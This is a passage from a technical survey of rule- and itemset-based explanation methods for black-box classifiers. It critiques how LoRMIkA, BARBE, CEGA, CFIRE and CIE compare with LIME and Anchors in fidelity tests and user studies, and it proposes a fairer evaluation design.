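For the same man, Anchors gives a rule with ten features, and LORE gives a rule whose only condition is that he is at most 27 years old. LoRMIkA's rule is easier to read than the Anchors rule and more specific than the LORE rule, but this is not evidence that it describes the random forest better.

The fourth row is a counterfactual rule. Rajapaksha and colleagues suggest that the man's predicted risk will fall if he does not reoffend for about two years. But the rule also requires fewer than four prior offences, and he already has four, so he would not satisfy it just by growing older. The rule describes other people in the neighbourhood. Finding out how this defendant's prediction would change requires changing his age and querying the random forest again.

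In tests on four datasets, LoRMIkA's rules nearly always had higher coverage and lift than those of Anchors and LORE. However, each method's rules were scored in its own neighbourhood, and the lift comparison is unfair to Anchors. Rajapaksha and colleagues wrongly assume that every record in an Anchors neighbourhood has the input's label, which would make lift equal to precision and so never more than 1. For the loan applicant, INCOME with LOWDEBT has a precision of 1, but only a quarter of the perturbed applicants are approved when no feature is fixed, so the lift is 4.

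### Altered records and significant rules

BARBE (Black-box Association Rule-Based Explanation) learns its rules entirely from artificial records. It divides numerical features into ranges, alters the input's values and uses the black box to label the results. For text, it deletes random words. It needs only labels from the black box, not probabilities.

The rules come from SigDirect, an associative classifier that selects rules by statistical significance instead of minimum support and confidence. SigDirect builds itemsets level by level, as Apriori does, but uses Fisher's exact test to discard those not significantly associated with a label. It also removes redundant rules. BARBE shows the user the remaining rules that match the input, with their support, confidence and *p*-values.

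BARBE also ranks the features, scoring each one by the sum of the supports of the matching rules that contain it. Motallebi and colleagues tried several measures and chose this one because its rankings agreed best with the features that the black box used.

In the loan example, suppose BARBE varies all four features independently, with both values equally likely. The table counts support as the share of records that have both the itemset and the label:

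| Itemset | Support with "approve" | Confidence for "approve" |
|---|---|---|
| INCOME | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| LOWDEBT | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| INCOME and LOWDEBT | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| PAYSLIP | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| PAYSLIP and LOWDEBT | 0.125 | 0.50 |

PAYSLIP alone has a confidence equal to the base rate, so it fails the significance test. Adding it to LOWDEBT is redundant because LOWDEBT alone has the same confidence. If SigDirect keeps the first three rules, INCOME and LOWDEBT each score 0.5, and PAYSLIP and PHONE score 0.

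Summed support has some of the weaknesses of CIE's summed confidence. Overlapping rules add to a feature's score several times. The score also depends on how many values a feature has. If all values are equally likely, a yes-or-no feature keeps its original value in half of the altered records, but a feature with five ranges keeps its original range in only a fifth. Rules that include the five-range feature therefore tend to have lower support, even if that feature affects the black box's prediction just as much.

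The *p*-values also need careful interpretation because they depend on how many altered records the user creates. Suppose a feature raises the chance of approval only from 25% to 28%. With 500 altered records, half of them with the feature, the *p*-value would typically be about 0.2. With 5,000, it would be about 0.01. The larger sample makes the small effect easier to detect without making it more important.

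Motallebi and colleagues also apply BARBE to a classifier that labelled the sentence "A movie where tensions build and conflicts arise" as negative. One of BARBE's rules combines "conflicts" and "arise", and another uses only "tensions". LIME gives the largest weight to "movie", and Anchors returns only "conflicts". Motallebi and colleagues consider "movie" a poor reason for a negative label and prefer BARBE's explanation. But the classifier may have relied on "movie", and an explanation that left the word out would then be less faithful, even if it seemed more sensible.

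### BARBE's test with a known answer

Motallebi and colleagues used a decision tree in place of the black box so that they could check explanations against the features the tree had used. The tree applied at most five tests to each record. They compared BARBE, LIME and Anchors on 11 datasets, with 5,000 artificial records per explanation.

Their first measure, F<sub>0.5</sub>, combines precision and recall. Precision here is the share of the features in the explanation that the tree really used, and recall is the share of the features used by the tree that appear in the explanation. With precision *P* and recall *R*,

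F<sub>0.5</sub> = 1.25 × *P* × *R* / (0.25 × *P* + *R*).

This formula gives more weight to precision than to recall. Suppose the tree used four features. An explanation that names only two of them has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so it scores 0.83. One that lists ten features, including all four, has a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.45. The measure therefore disadvantages LIME, which ranked all the available features in this test.

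The second measure, rank-biased overlap (RBO), compares the order of the features. It looks at the top feature in both lists, then the top two, the top three and so on:

RBO = (1 − *p*) × Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *p*<sup>*d*−1</sup> × *A*<sub>*d*</sub>,

where *A*<sub>*d*</sub> is the share of the top *d* features that the two lists have in common, and *p* is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller *p* gives more weight to the top of the list. The measure needs a correct order, which is debatable for a decision tree. If a record has to pass four tests to receive its label, the first test is no more necessary than the last.

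| | BARBE | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average F<sub>0.5</sub> | 0.662 | 0.559 | 0.515 |
| Datasets with the best F<sub>0.5</sub> | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Average RBO | 0.455 | 0.476 | 0.406 |
| Datasets with the best RBO | 6 | 1 | 4 |

BARBE was clearly the best at identifying the right features, although it came last on a hepatitis dataset, with an F<sub>0.5</sub> of 0.340. For ranking them in the right order, BARBE had the best RBO on the most datasets, but four of its six wins were by less than 0.02. LIME had a higher average RBO than BARBE, mainly because of one heart disease dataset, where LIME scored 0.776 and BARBE 0.427.

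The three methods were also judged on different cases. Motallebi and colleagues counted BARBE's explanations only where its rules predicted the right label. They excluded a LIME explanation if its linear model scored the label below 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of labels. This cut-off is 0.5 with two labels but 0.1 with ten, so a LIME explanation could count even if its model clearly failed to reproduce the prediction. Anchors has no surrogate to check, so all its explanations counted, including bad ones.

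These exclusions could have a large effect. If BARBE's rules gave the wrong label for 22% of the records and its explanations for those records scored zero, its average F<sub>0.5</sub> over all records would be about 0.52, the same as for Anchors. Motallebi and colleagues do not report how many records they left out.

### Telling INCOME from PAYSLIP

The explanation depends heavily on where the records come from. In the loan example, LoRMIkA's explanation would leave out the applicant's income. The nearest refused applicants differ from the applicant only in LOWDEBT, because someone without a sufficient income also lacks a payslip and so differs in two features. The neighbourhood would contain at least 40 refused applicants with too much debt and none without a sufficient income, so LOWDEBT alone would have a confidence of 1 for "approve".

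A larger neighbourhood would not separate INCOME from PAYSLIP either. LoRMIkA's formulas change all numerical features by the same factor, so two features that are equal in every neighbour stay equal in every new record. They also stay equal when both values are copied from one neighbour.

| Method | Source of the records | How it chooses rules | How it scores them | Can it tell INCOME from PAYSLIP? |
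|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE | Nearest real records | Associative classifier L3 | Change in the prediction when features are omitted | Yes, through the scores |
| PALEX | Artificial records guided by frequent patterns | Contrast patterns | Growth rate | Not if the patterns keep the two features together |
| LoRMIkA | Nearest real records and mixtures of them | The *k* best by a chosen measure | Confidence, lift, leverage, coverage or support | No |
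| BARBE | Altered copies of the input | Significance tests in SigDirect | Support, confidence and *p*-value | Yes, if it varies them separately |

### Itemsets mined from other explanations

Another approach uses an existing method to identify the important features, then looks for itemsets in its explanations. *Explaining Predictions by Characteristic Rules* (Alkhatib, Boström and Vazirgiannis, 2024) describes CEGA (Characteristic Explanatory General Association rules), which collects LIME, Anchors or SHAP explanations for many records and turns each into itemsets. SHAP is a weight-based method that averages a feature's effect over different combinations of the other features. An Anchors rule becomes an itemset of its conditions and label. For LIME and SHAP, the highest-ranked features become items, each grouped with the label it supports. Apriori then finds rules that summarise the whole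 collection.

On the loan data, PAYSLIP would rarely appear in these itemsets if the explanations came from Anchors or from LIME with independent sampling. CEGA can therefore avoid mixing up the two features as CIE does, but any mistakes in the original explanations carry over to its results.

CEGA normally produces characteristic rules, which start from the label and describe what is typical of it. The confidence it reports for these rules is therefore class support, but counted over explanations rather than people. In its rules for a German credit dataset, "no credits/all paid" has a confidence of 1.0 for bad customers, and "all paid" has 0.953. These are different values of the same feature, so no customer can have both. Both scores can be high because CEGA also uses absent values. If the absence of "all paid" supports the label "good", CEGA adds "all paid" to the itemset for "bad".

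Alkhatib and colleagues tested CEGA on 20 datasets with two labels each. When built on Anchors, CEGA was about as faithful to the black box as the full set of Anchors rules but needed only 3 to 20 rules per dataset instead of 9 to 842. They then compared the fidelity of CEGA built on different explanations, using AUC, the probability that the rules score a random record with one label above a random record with the other. The average rank, where 1 is best, was 1.78 with SHAP, 1.83 with Anchors and 2.40 with LIME.

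LIME was not always worse than the other methods, and on a dataset of board positions from Jungle Chess, the LIME version had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.91 for Anchors and 0.68 for SHAP. Part of the average difference may come from the conversion into itemsets, because Alkhatib and colleagues ignored weights below 0.01 for both LIME and SHAP, although the two methods' weights need not be on the same scale.

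CFIRE (Closed Frequent Itemset Rules from Explanations) mines sets of important features, ignoring their values (Müller, Toborek et al., 2025). It limits the search to closed itemsets, which are sets that would occur in fewer explanations if any feature were added. In the paper's example, six explanations name the features *bce*, *abde*, *abde*, *abce*, *abcde* and *bcd*. The set *bde* occurs in three of them, but always together with *a*, so *abde* is closed and *bde* is not. Of the 19 itemsets that occur in at least half of the explanations, only 7 are closed. These 7 contain the same information as all 19, so CFIRE can find long combinations without listing all their subsets.

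For each closed set, CFIRE finds the smallest ranges that contain the feature values of the records that support the set. If these ranges also include many records with another label, a decision tree divides them. CFIRE then selects a small number of rules that together cover the records with each label. Unlike CIE, CFIRE doesn't need the user to choose the ranges.

Müller and colleagues tested CFIRE on 700 neural networks, 50 for each of 14 datasets. For all but 13 networks, CFIRE found at least one rule for every label and predicted better than chance. When limited to the same number of rules, Anchors failed to do this for 564 networks. Without the limit, Anchors failed for only 65 but needed about 2.2 times as many rules as CFIRE.

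CEGA did poorly in the same study. Its F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, was only 0.29 on a dataset of spam emails. Alkhatib and colleagues had reported scores between 0.88 and 0.91 on that dataset, but they explained boosted trees instead of neural networks and combined the rules with naive Bayes, so the studies are not directly comparable.

CFIRE can choose between explanations from LIME, a version of SHAP, and Integrated Gradients, which needs the network's gradients and so does not work on a true black box. The choice can change the reasons CFIRE gives for a prediction without changing the fidelity much. For a network that predicted whether people would give blood, CFIRE with LIME used a recent donation as a sign that someone would donate. With Integrated Gradients, it used the time since the last donation only in its rule for people who would not. The F1 scores were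 0.899 and 0.895, too close to give much reason to prefer either explanation.

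## What head-to-head tests have measured

The paper that introduced CIE compared it with LIME and MUSE, mainly on fidelity. Other researchers have compared LIME with Anchors, either on classifiers whose logic they knew or by asking people to predict a model's output. LIME is the only method in both sets of tests, so they do not show whether CIE performs better than Anchors.

### CIE against LIME and MUSE

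Moradi and Samwald used three tabular datasets and three text datasets. The tabular ones were Adult, Compas (more than 37,000 criminal defendants with low, medium or high risk scores) and a set of more than 2,000 people with or without thyroid disease. The text ones were TREC, phrases from film reviews graded on five levels of sentiment, and text messages labelled as spam or not spam. They trained a neural network, a support vector machine and boosted decision trees on the tables, and an LSTM (a neural network that reads words in order) on the texts.

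Moradi and Samwald then explained the predictions on test records and counted how often each method gave the same label as the black box. LIME could use up to ten features per explanation. They wrote their own version of MUSE and added two simple baselines, a greedy method that picks the most important features for each label and a method that picks features at random.

| Dataset | Black box | CIE | MUSE | LIME | Greedy | Random |
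|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Neural network | 0.917 | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.561 |
| Compas | Neural network | 0.904 | 0.865 | 0.822 | 0.759 | 0.530 |
| Thyroid | Neural network | 0.882 | 0.829 | 0.896 | 0.740 | 0.497 |
| Thyroid | Support vector machine | 0.889 | 0.811 | 0.881 | 0.735 | 0.499 |
| Thyroid | Boosted trees | 0.870 | 0.817 | 0.873 | 0.721 | 0.474 |
| TREC | LSTM | 0.925 | 0.754 | 0.859 | 0.744 | 0.513 |
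| Film reviews | LSTM | 0.891 | 0.722 | 0.840 | 0.715 | 0.507 |
| Text messages | LSTM | 0.910 | 0.731 | 0.832 | 0.723 | 0.489 |

CIE also led for the other two classifiers on Adult and Compas, so it had the highest fidelity in 10 of 12 combinations. LIME had the highest fidelity in the remaining two, both on the thyroid data, though the gap for the boosted trees was only 0.003, or about six people in 2,000. Moradi and Samwald suggest that LIME does well on the thyroid data because many of the features are continuous and have a nearly linear relationship with the label.

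MUSE outperformed LIME on the Adult and Compas datasets but trailed CIE by about 17 percentage points on every text dataset. The gap on text is consistent with the argument that frequent words are weak indicators of a text's label, although MUSE was not designed for text.

The same paper compares descriptions of whole classes. For LIME, Moradi and Samwald collected the features that appeared most often in its explanations for each label. LIME's fidelity on TREC rose from 0.604 with 10 words per label to 0.857 with 50, the most they tried. CIE reached 0.887. The last ten words added only 0.007 to LIME's score, so a longer list would probably not have closed the gap. On the thyroid data, LIME was again slightly ahead, with 0.837 against CIE's 0.829.

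CIE's descriptions of a whole model were also shorter. On TREC, CIE needed 40 itemsets for a fidelity of 76%, while LIME needed 70 weighted words and MUSE needed 80 itemsets. An itemset can contain several words, but CIE's descriptions were still the shortest when Moradi and Samwald counted single items instead.

### Results on medical texts

Moradi and Samwald tested BioCIE on three collections of medical text. BioText has more than 3,500 passages sorted by how they relate diseases to treatments. AIMed has more than 2,000 passages sorted by whether they describe an interaction between proteins. The third has more than 550 articles about 26 hereditary diseases. The black boxes were an LSTM, a support vector machine and BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical writing. The table gives the lowest and highest fidelity across the three.

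| Method | BioText | AIMed | Hereditary diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioCIE | 0.908–0.922 | 0.910–0.931 | 0.889–0.921 |
| LIME | 0.807–0.849 | 0.834–0.855 | 0.793–0.830 |
| MUSE | 0.758–0.775 | 0.770–0.788 | 0.746–0.761 |
| Greedy | 0.670–0.691 | 0.653–0.677 | 0.641–0.665 |

BioCIE won all nine comparisons. To reach 80% fidelity on single predictions, it needed four itemsets on average, while LIME needed 5.5 weighted words. MUSE never reached 80%. But BioCIE differs from LIME both in counting real records and in replacing words with medical concepts. Moradi and Samwald did not include a version of CIE that used the original words, so the results don't show how much each change contributes.

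Moradi and Samwald kept a tenth of each dataset for testing, which leaves only about 55 articles for the 26 hereditary diseases. Changing the label of one article would change the fidelity by about 0.018. BioCIE's fidelity scores for the LSTM and the support vector machine, 0.915 and 0.921, differ by a third of that, so they can't both be simple proportions of one test set of this size.

A separate paper by Moradi and Samwald, on disease and treatment texts, probably isn't a second confirmation of the BioCIE results. It reports a fidelity of 0.917 for CIE, 0.849 for LIME and 0.775 for MUSE when explaining BioBERT on BioText, and 0.908, 0.836 and 0.771 when explaining an LSTM. All six scores are identical to those in the BioCIE paper, yet the two papers describe different tests. One kept a fifth of the passages for testing and the other a tenth, and MUSE used medical concepts in one and words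 in the other. Two different experiments are unlikely to match to three decimals on all six scores, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong, and the numbers should count as a single result.

All of these results come from CIE's inventors, Moradi and Samwald. The later tests of BARBE and CFIRE compared them with LIME, Anchors or CEGA, not CIE, so they are not replications. Moradi and Samwald have published their code, which would make an independent test easier.

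### What the fidelity scores leave open

Fidelity at the explained input is easy to achieve because every method has access to the black box's label for that input. A method that repeated this label next to three random features would score 1. Anchors would also score 1, since an anchor always predicts that label.

This may be one reason none of the three CIE papers includes Anchors as a baseline, although Sarpong and Commey describe it as a common baseline, even for weight-based methods. Moradi and Samwald themselves liken CIE to Anchors because both produce concise explanations. Comparing the two would have required other measures, such as precision and coverage on inputs other than the one explained.

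CIE infers its label from itemsets instead of copying the black box's label, but that label can still leak into the itemsets. None of the papers states that Moradi and Samwald mined the itemsets on one set of predictions and measured fidelity on another. If they mined the test predictions, a word that occurs in only one test text would always be associated with that text's label. For example, if a black box labeled texts by coin toss and each text contained a few words found nowhere else, CIE could match almost every label on the texts it had mined, but only about half on new texts.

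The scores also need a realistic floor. On Adult, a method that always answered "$50,000 or less" would match the neural network about 75% of the time. CIE's own figures for women make it possible to estimate this share. About 32.4% of the people are women, 89.1% of the women get the lower-income label, and women make up 38.6% of everyone with that label. The label's share of all predictions is therefore roughly

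0.324 × 0.891 / 0.386 ≈ 0.75.

The greedy baseline scores between 0.762 and 0.767 on Adult, barely better than this constant answer. CIE, MUSE and LIME beat it by more, but an overall score can be high even when results for the rarer label are poor. CIE's score of 0.917 means that it disagrees with the network on 8.3% of people. If the network had placed all of them in the higher-income group, which is about a quarter of the total, CIE would be wrong for about a third of that group. For LIME, the figure would be almost two thirds. These are worst cases, and Moradi and Samwald do not report fidelity for each label. Fidelity for each label matters particularly for CIE because its summed score tends to favour common labels.

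The random baseline is harder to understand. It scores about 0.5 on tasks with two, five and 50 labels, although pure guessing among 50 labels would match only 2% of the time. The baseline may well beat guessing, because random words from a label's questions carry some information, but the paper does not explain how the baseline chooses a label or how LIME's weights were converted into one of 50 labels. LIME normally fits a linear model to the probability of one label at a time, so the outcome depends on whether Moradi and Samwald fitted one model per label or applied a cut-off to a single model.

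Even perfect fidelity on new records would not show that the reasons are right. On the loan classifier, CIE reaches 100% fidelity with a minimum confidence of 0.5 and up to three items, although PAYSLIP appears among its reasons for approval. Testing the reasons requires a black box whose logic is known, or inputs in which features such as INCOME and PAYSLIP differ.

### How users rated CIE

In Moradi and Samwald's user study, 20 people with a background in AI or a related field each judged 18 cases from Adult, Compas, TREC and the text messages. For each case, they saw the input, its true label, the neural network's label and an explanation from CIE, LIME or MUSE. They rated the explanation from 1 to 5 on its size, its relevance to the task, how easy it was to understand and how easily they could infer the model's behaviour from it.

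| Method | Texts | Tables | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIE | 3.33 | 3.49 | 3.41 |
| LIME | 2.74 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| MUSE | 1.24 | 2.24 | 1.74 |

The participants clearly liked CIE's explanations best, though the paper gives no confidence intervals. Size was one of the four criteria, which favors a method with short explanations whether or not they are correct. Relevance to the task can also mislead, because an accurate explanation has to mention what the classifier relies on, even if it is irrelevant to the task.

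Participants saw the network's label in every case and never had to predict it, so the ratings do not show that people could predict the model better. A high rating for "easy to infer the model's behaviour" records their impression, and later experiments on LIME and Anchors suggest that such impressions do not reliably indicate how well people can predict a model.

### LIME and Anchors on simple text classifiers

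In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, Lopardo and Garreau (2022) tested LIME and Anchors on classifiers they wrote themselves, so they could check the explanations against the words the classifiers used. They used restaurant, Yelp and film reviews, explained only positive predictions, and ran each method 100 times on their examples.

When the classifier depended on a single word, both LIME and Anchors found it. The next classifier labeled a review positive if it contained "good", or if it contained both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gave "good" the largest weight and gave "not" and "bad" smaller, equal weights. Anchors returned only "good", which is enough by itself for a positive label.

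Anchors can omit a repeated word even when the classifier requires it. Lopardo and Garreau tested a classifier that required both "very" and "good". For the sentence "Food is very very very very good!", the anchor included both words. When they added a fifth "very", the anchor no longer included "very", although the classifier still required it.

The reason lies in how this version of Anchors alters a text. It treats each occurrence of a word separately and replaces it with a placeholder half the time, unless the rule protects it. Suppose the rule protects only "good" and the sentence contains "very" *m* times. The label stays positive as long as at least one "very" survives, so the rule's precision is

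1 − (1/2)<sup>*m*</sup>.

With four occurrences of "very", the precision of "good" alone is 0.938, just below the usual threshold of 0.95. With five it is 0.969, so "good" alone qualifies as an anchor, and Anchors selects it because it is shorter. With a threshold of 0.99, the same problem would occur at seven occurrences. LIME removes all occurrences of a word at once, so repetition does not affect its weights for such a classifier.

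Lopardo and Garreau also used logistic models, which add up a weight for each word, so the weights give a correct ranking of the words in a review. In one model, "good" had a weight of +5, "love" had −1 and all other words had zero. LIME identified both "good" and "love", while Anchors returned only "good".

The methods were compared on whole datasets by how closely their chosen words matched those the logistic model treated as most important. For an anchor of *N* words, the score was the number of words it shared with the model's top *N*, divided by the number of different words in the two lists combined. LIME's top *N* words were scored the same way. Anchors scored 0.67 on restaurant reviews, 0.29 on Yelp and 0.22 on the longer film reviews. LIME scored higher overall and was also faster on long texts, averaging 0.73 seconds on the film reviews compared with 34 seconds for Anchors.

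This measure favors LIME. A logistic model adds up contributions much as LIME's own surrogate does, and LIME is designed to rank words by importance, while Anchors searches for a small set that is sufficient. If either of two words alone would make a review positive, an anchor with the second most important word is valid but scores 0. The repeated-word experiment is stronger evidence against Anchors because the method left out a word that the classifier needed.

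When users collect several anchors, two may apply to the same input but give different labels, so the user would not know which label to expect. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this possibility in 2018 but thought it unlikely because each anchor must be highly precise. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) describes a rerun of their experiments on the Adult, Lending Club and former-prisoner datasets. With anchors for every validation record, there were conflicting pairs for every model on every dataset. They were often rarest for random forests and most common for logistic regression.

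### The 2018 experiment with "I don't know"

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations helped 26 students predict a model's output. The students, who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course, first looked at ten predictions without explanations and then predicted the model's output on ten new records. They repeated the prediction task after seeing one explanation and again after seeing two. The researchers told them to answer only if they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

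The table shows how many cases the students answered and how many of those answers were right. The last two columns give the estimated shares of all cases that the students answered correctly and incorrectly, calculated by multiplying the averages.

| Data and explanations | Answered | Right when answered | Right, of all cases | Wrong, of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, none | 79.6% | 54.8% | 44% | 36% |
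| Adult, one from LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 61% | 28% |
| Adult, one from Anchors | 43.1% | 100% | 43% | 0% |
| Adult, two from LIME | 78.5% | 89.9% | 71% | 8% |
| Adult, two from Anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | 54% | 8% |
| Former prisoners, none | 63.5% | 83.1% | 53% | 11% |
| Former prisoners, one from LIME | 55.4% | 98.1% | 54% | 1% |
| Former prisoners, one from Anchors | 24.6% | 97.8% | 24% | 1% |
| Former prisoners, two from LIME | 63.1% | 72.9% | 46% | 17% |
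| Former prisoners, two from Anchors | 45.4% | 95.8% | 43% | 2% |

Ribeiro and colleagues emphasise the third column, where Anchors did well throughout and LIME varied widely. However, LIME led to a higher share of right answers among all cases in all four comparisons. After seeing one anchor for Adult, students gave about as many right answers as they had without any explanation, but the anchor stopped them from answering when they would have been wrong. That is valuable when mistakes have serious consequences, but less so when someone has to make a prediction in every case.

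Students were also faster with Anchors, taking 10 to 19 seconds per prediction on these two datasets, compared with 24 to 38 seconds with LIME. In a similar test with questions about a picture, the share of right answers fell from 61.5% to 57.5% with LIME and rose to 93% with Anchors. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred Anchors.

The same paper has a larger test with simulated users. A user who applied every LIME explanation to every record was right 66–81% of the time, while one who applied an anchor only where its conditions held was right 93–99.7% of the time. Ribeiro and colleagues then let the LIME user answer only when the linear model gave a high enough probability. They set the cut-off so that both methods were equally precise, using test answers that a real user would not have. LIME then covered more records than Anchors on Adult, about 17–22% against 8–11%, but fewer on the Lending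 Club data.

### Predictions without the option to abstain

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a computer science or statistics course. They used Adult and a set of film reviews, with a neural network for each, and collected 2,166 responses. Their design differed from earlier studies in four ways:

- The inputs that students had to predict were not the ones whose explanations they had seen, or were altered versions of them.
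- Students first made predictions without explanations, which gave a baseline.
- The network was right in half the cases and wrong in the other half, so knowing the true label did not help.
- Students had to answer every time.

Students did two tasks. In the first, they studied 16 examples, predicted the network's output on new inputs, then studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated their predictions. In the second, they saw an input with the network's label and predicted how the network would label an altered version, first without an explanation of the original and then with one. The table combines both tasks and gives 95% confidence intervals for the changes.

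| | Adult | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Change with LIME, in percentage points | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +1.0 ± 9.6 |
| Change with Anchors, in percentage points | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +1.7 ± 9.4 |

Hase and Bansal tested five methods on two datasets, and only LIME on Adult gave a statistically significant improvement (*p* = 0.014). This is weaker evidence than the same *p*-value from a single test, because if none of the ten combinations had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one *p*-value this low would still be about 13%. The difference between LIME and Anchors on Adult is 6.2 points, with an uncertainty of roughly ±12, so the study does not establish that LIME is better.

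Forcing an answer removes the main advantage that Anchors had in 2018. For example, the network classified a review beginning "A bittersweet film" as positive, and the anchor was "bittersweet". Students then had to predict the label for a version beginning "A teary film", but the rule no longer applied, so it didn't help them. LIME gave five words, including three that had changed, weights below 0.04 each, and these weights also gave no indication that the label would become negative.

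LIME may have benefited from how Hase and Bansal displayed its explanations. They showed students the weights along with their sum, the predicted output and the intercept, which the usual display leaves out.

Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system "thought what it did". Higher ratings did not reliably go with better predictions. On Adult, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points. A relationship may still exist, but these results are a reason not to treat CIE's higher ratings as evidence of understanding.

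Computer simulations reproduce the ranking of the methods but add little to the evidence. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes a model that learned to predict the black box's output from records and their explanations. After 16 training examples, it was right 94.2% of the time with LIME, 89.2% with Anchors and 82.3% without explanations. The students had scored 81.9%, 75.8% and 70.7% on Adult. But the model was given the explanation of each record it had to predict. LIME's weights nearly reveal that record's label, so it is unsurprising that the model reached 100% accuracy with LIME after 100 examples.

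### A larger study of displays

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment with far more participants. The 438 people, mostly without expertise in machine learning, saw the decisions of a loan classifier trained on five features of the Adult data. Each person saw seven scenarios with one of six displays and had to say whether the model would approve the loan, which feature mattered most and which features pushed the decision towards yes or no.

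Of the six displays, LIME's had the highest average comprehension score (41.2) and Anchors' had the lowest (23.0). Most of this gap probably comes from the questions, because two of the three ask about the influence of individual features, which LIME shows directly and an anchor does not. Kaufman and colleagues also gave all displays the same ranking and sizes of feature effects, taken from SHAP by default, to isolate the effect of visual design. The experiment therefore compares ways of presenting explanations, not the algorithms that produce them.

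The study adds to the doubts about ratings. How well people thought they understood the model correlated only weakly with their scores (0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match). People who understood it better trusted it slightly less. The classifier favoured men, and people who noticed the bias trusted it less, so a good explanation may be poorly received when it describes a bad model.

### A fair test of all three methods

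The loan classifier shows why the choice of test inputs matters. Suppose a test uses CIE with a minimum confidence of 0.5 and up to three items, and LIME with equal weights. The table separates the eight combinations of feature values that occur in the lender's data from the eight that do not.

| Method | Fidelity on the eight real combinations | Fidelity on the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| CIE | 100% | 75% |
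| LIME | 100% | 100% |
| Always "refuse" | 75% | 75% |

CIE's errors occur for applicants with sufficient income and little debt but no payslip. For such an applicant who gave a phone number, CIE's totals are 2.0 for "approve" and 6.75 for "refuse", but the classifier approves the loan. The anchor INCOME with LOWDEBT covers two combinations in each group and gives the right label for all four. A test on real records alone would therefore miss the difference between CIE and the other methods.

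Testing only on altered records would also be flawed, because some of them describe people who can't exist. A fair test would report results for real and altered records separately and exclude combinations of values that are impossible by definition, such as contradictory education codes.

It would also divide the data into three parts. Researchers would mine CIE's itemsets on the first, choose settings such as the minimum confidence and LIME's kernel width on the second, and measure results on the third. All three methods would use the same words or ranges. Researchers would report fidelity for each label, alongside the score for always predicting the most common label.

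Because Anchors gives no label outside its rule, the researchers would also apply every explanation to other inputs and measure coverage and precision. For LIME, they would need a cut-off below which it gives no answer, as in the 2018 simulation, but they would choose it using the second part of the data. CIE could work the same way, with a minimum gap between its two highest totals. They could then compare the methods at equal coverage.

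Testing whether explanations give the right reasons requires some black boxes whose logic is known. These should include the cases that have caused trouble so far: features that always occur together, conditions that matter only jointly, rare words, repeated words and one very common label. Because LIME and Anchors identify different things, the answer key would need one list of every feature that can change the label for the given input and another of every minimal set of features that guarantees the label. An anchor would count as correct if it matched any one of these sets, and LIME would get credit for finding features that Anchors leaves out.

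The test with people would randomly assign participants to CIE, LIME, Anchors or no explanation. They would predict the model's output on inputs other than the ones explained, and the model would be right on half of these inputs, as in Hase and Bansal's study. Participants could first answer "I don't know" but would then have to guess. This would show whether an explanation helps people recognise what they don't know, as Anchors did in 2018, and whether it helps them predict the output when they have to answer.

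Hase and Bansal had about 200 responses per method on Adult, which gave an uncertainty of almost nine points for each method. Measuring the difference between two methods to within five points would take a much larger study than the existing ones, with about 1,200 responses per method and correspondingly more participants.

The choice of task would still limit what the results mean. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) criticises studies that only compare a fixed set of methods on one task, because the results don't help anyone choose an explanation for a different task. With the loan classifier, participants could predict the decision for a new applicant, advise a refused applicant on what to change, or find out whether the classifier uses the payslip. CIE might do well on the first task but would fail the third, because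 it can't distinguish PAYSLIP from INCOME.
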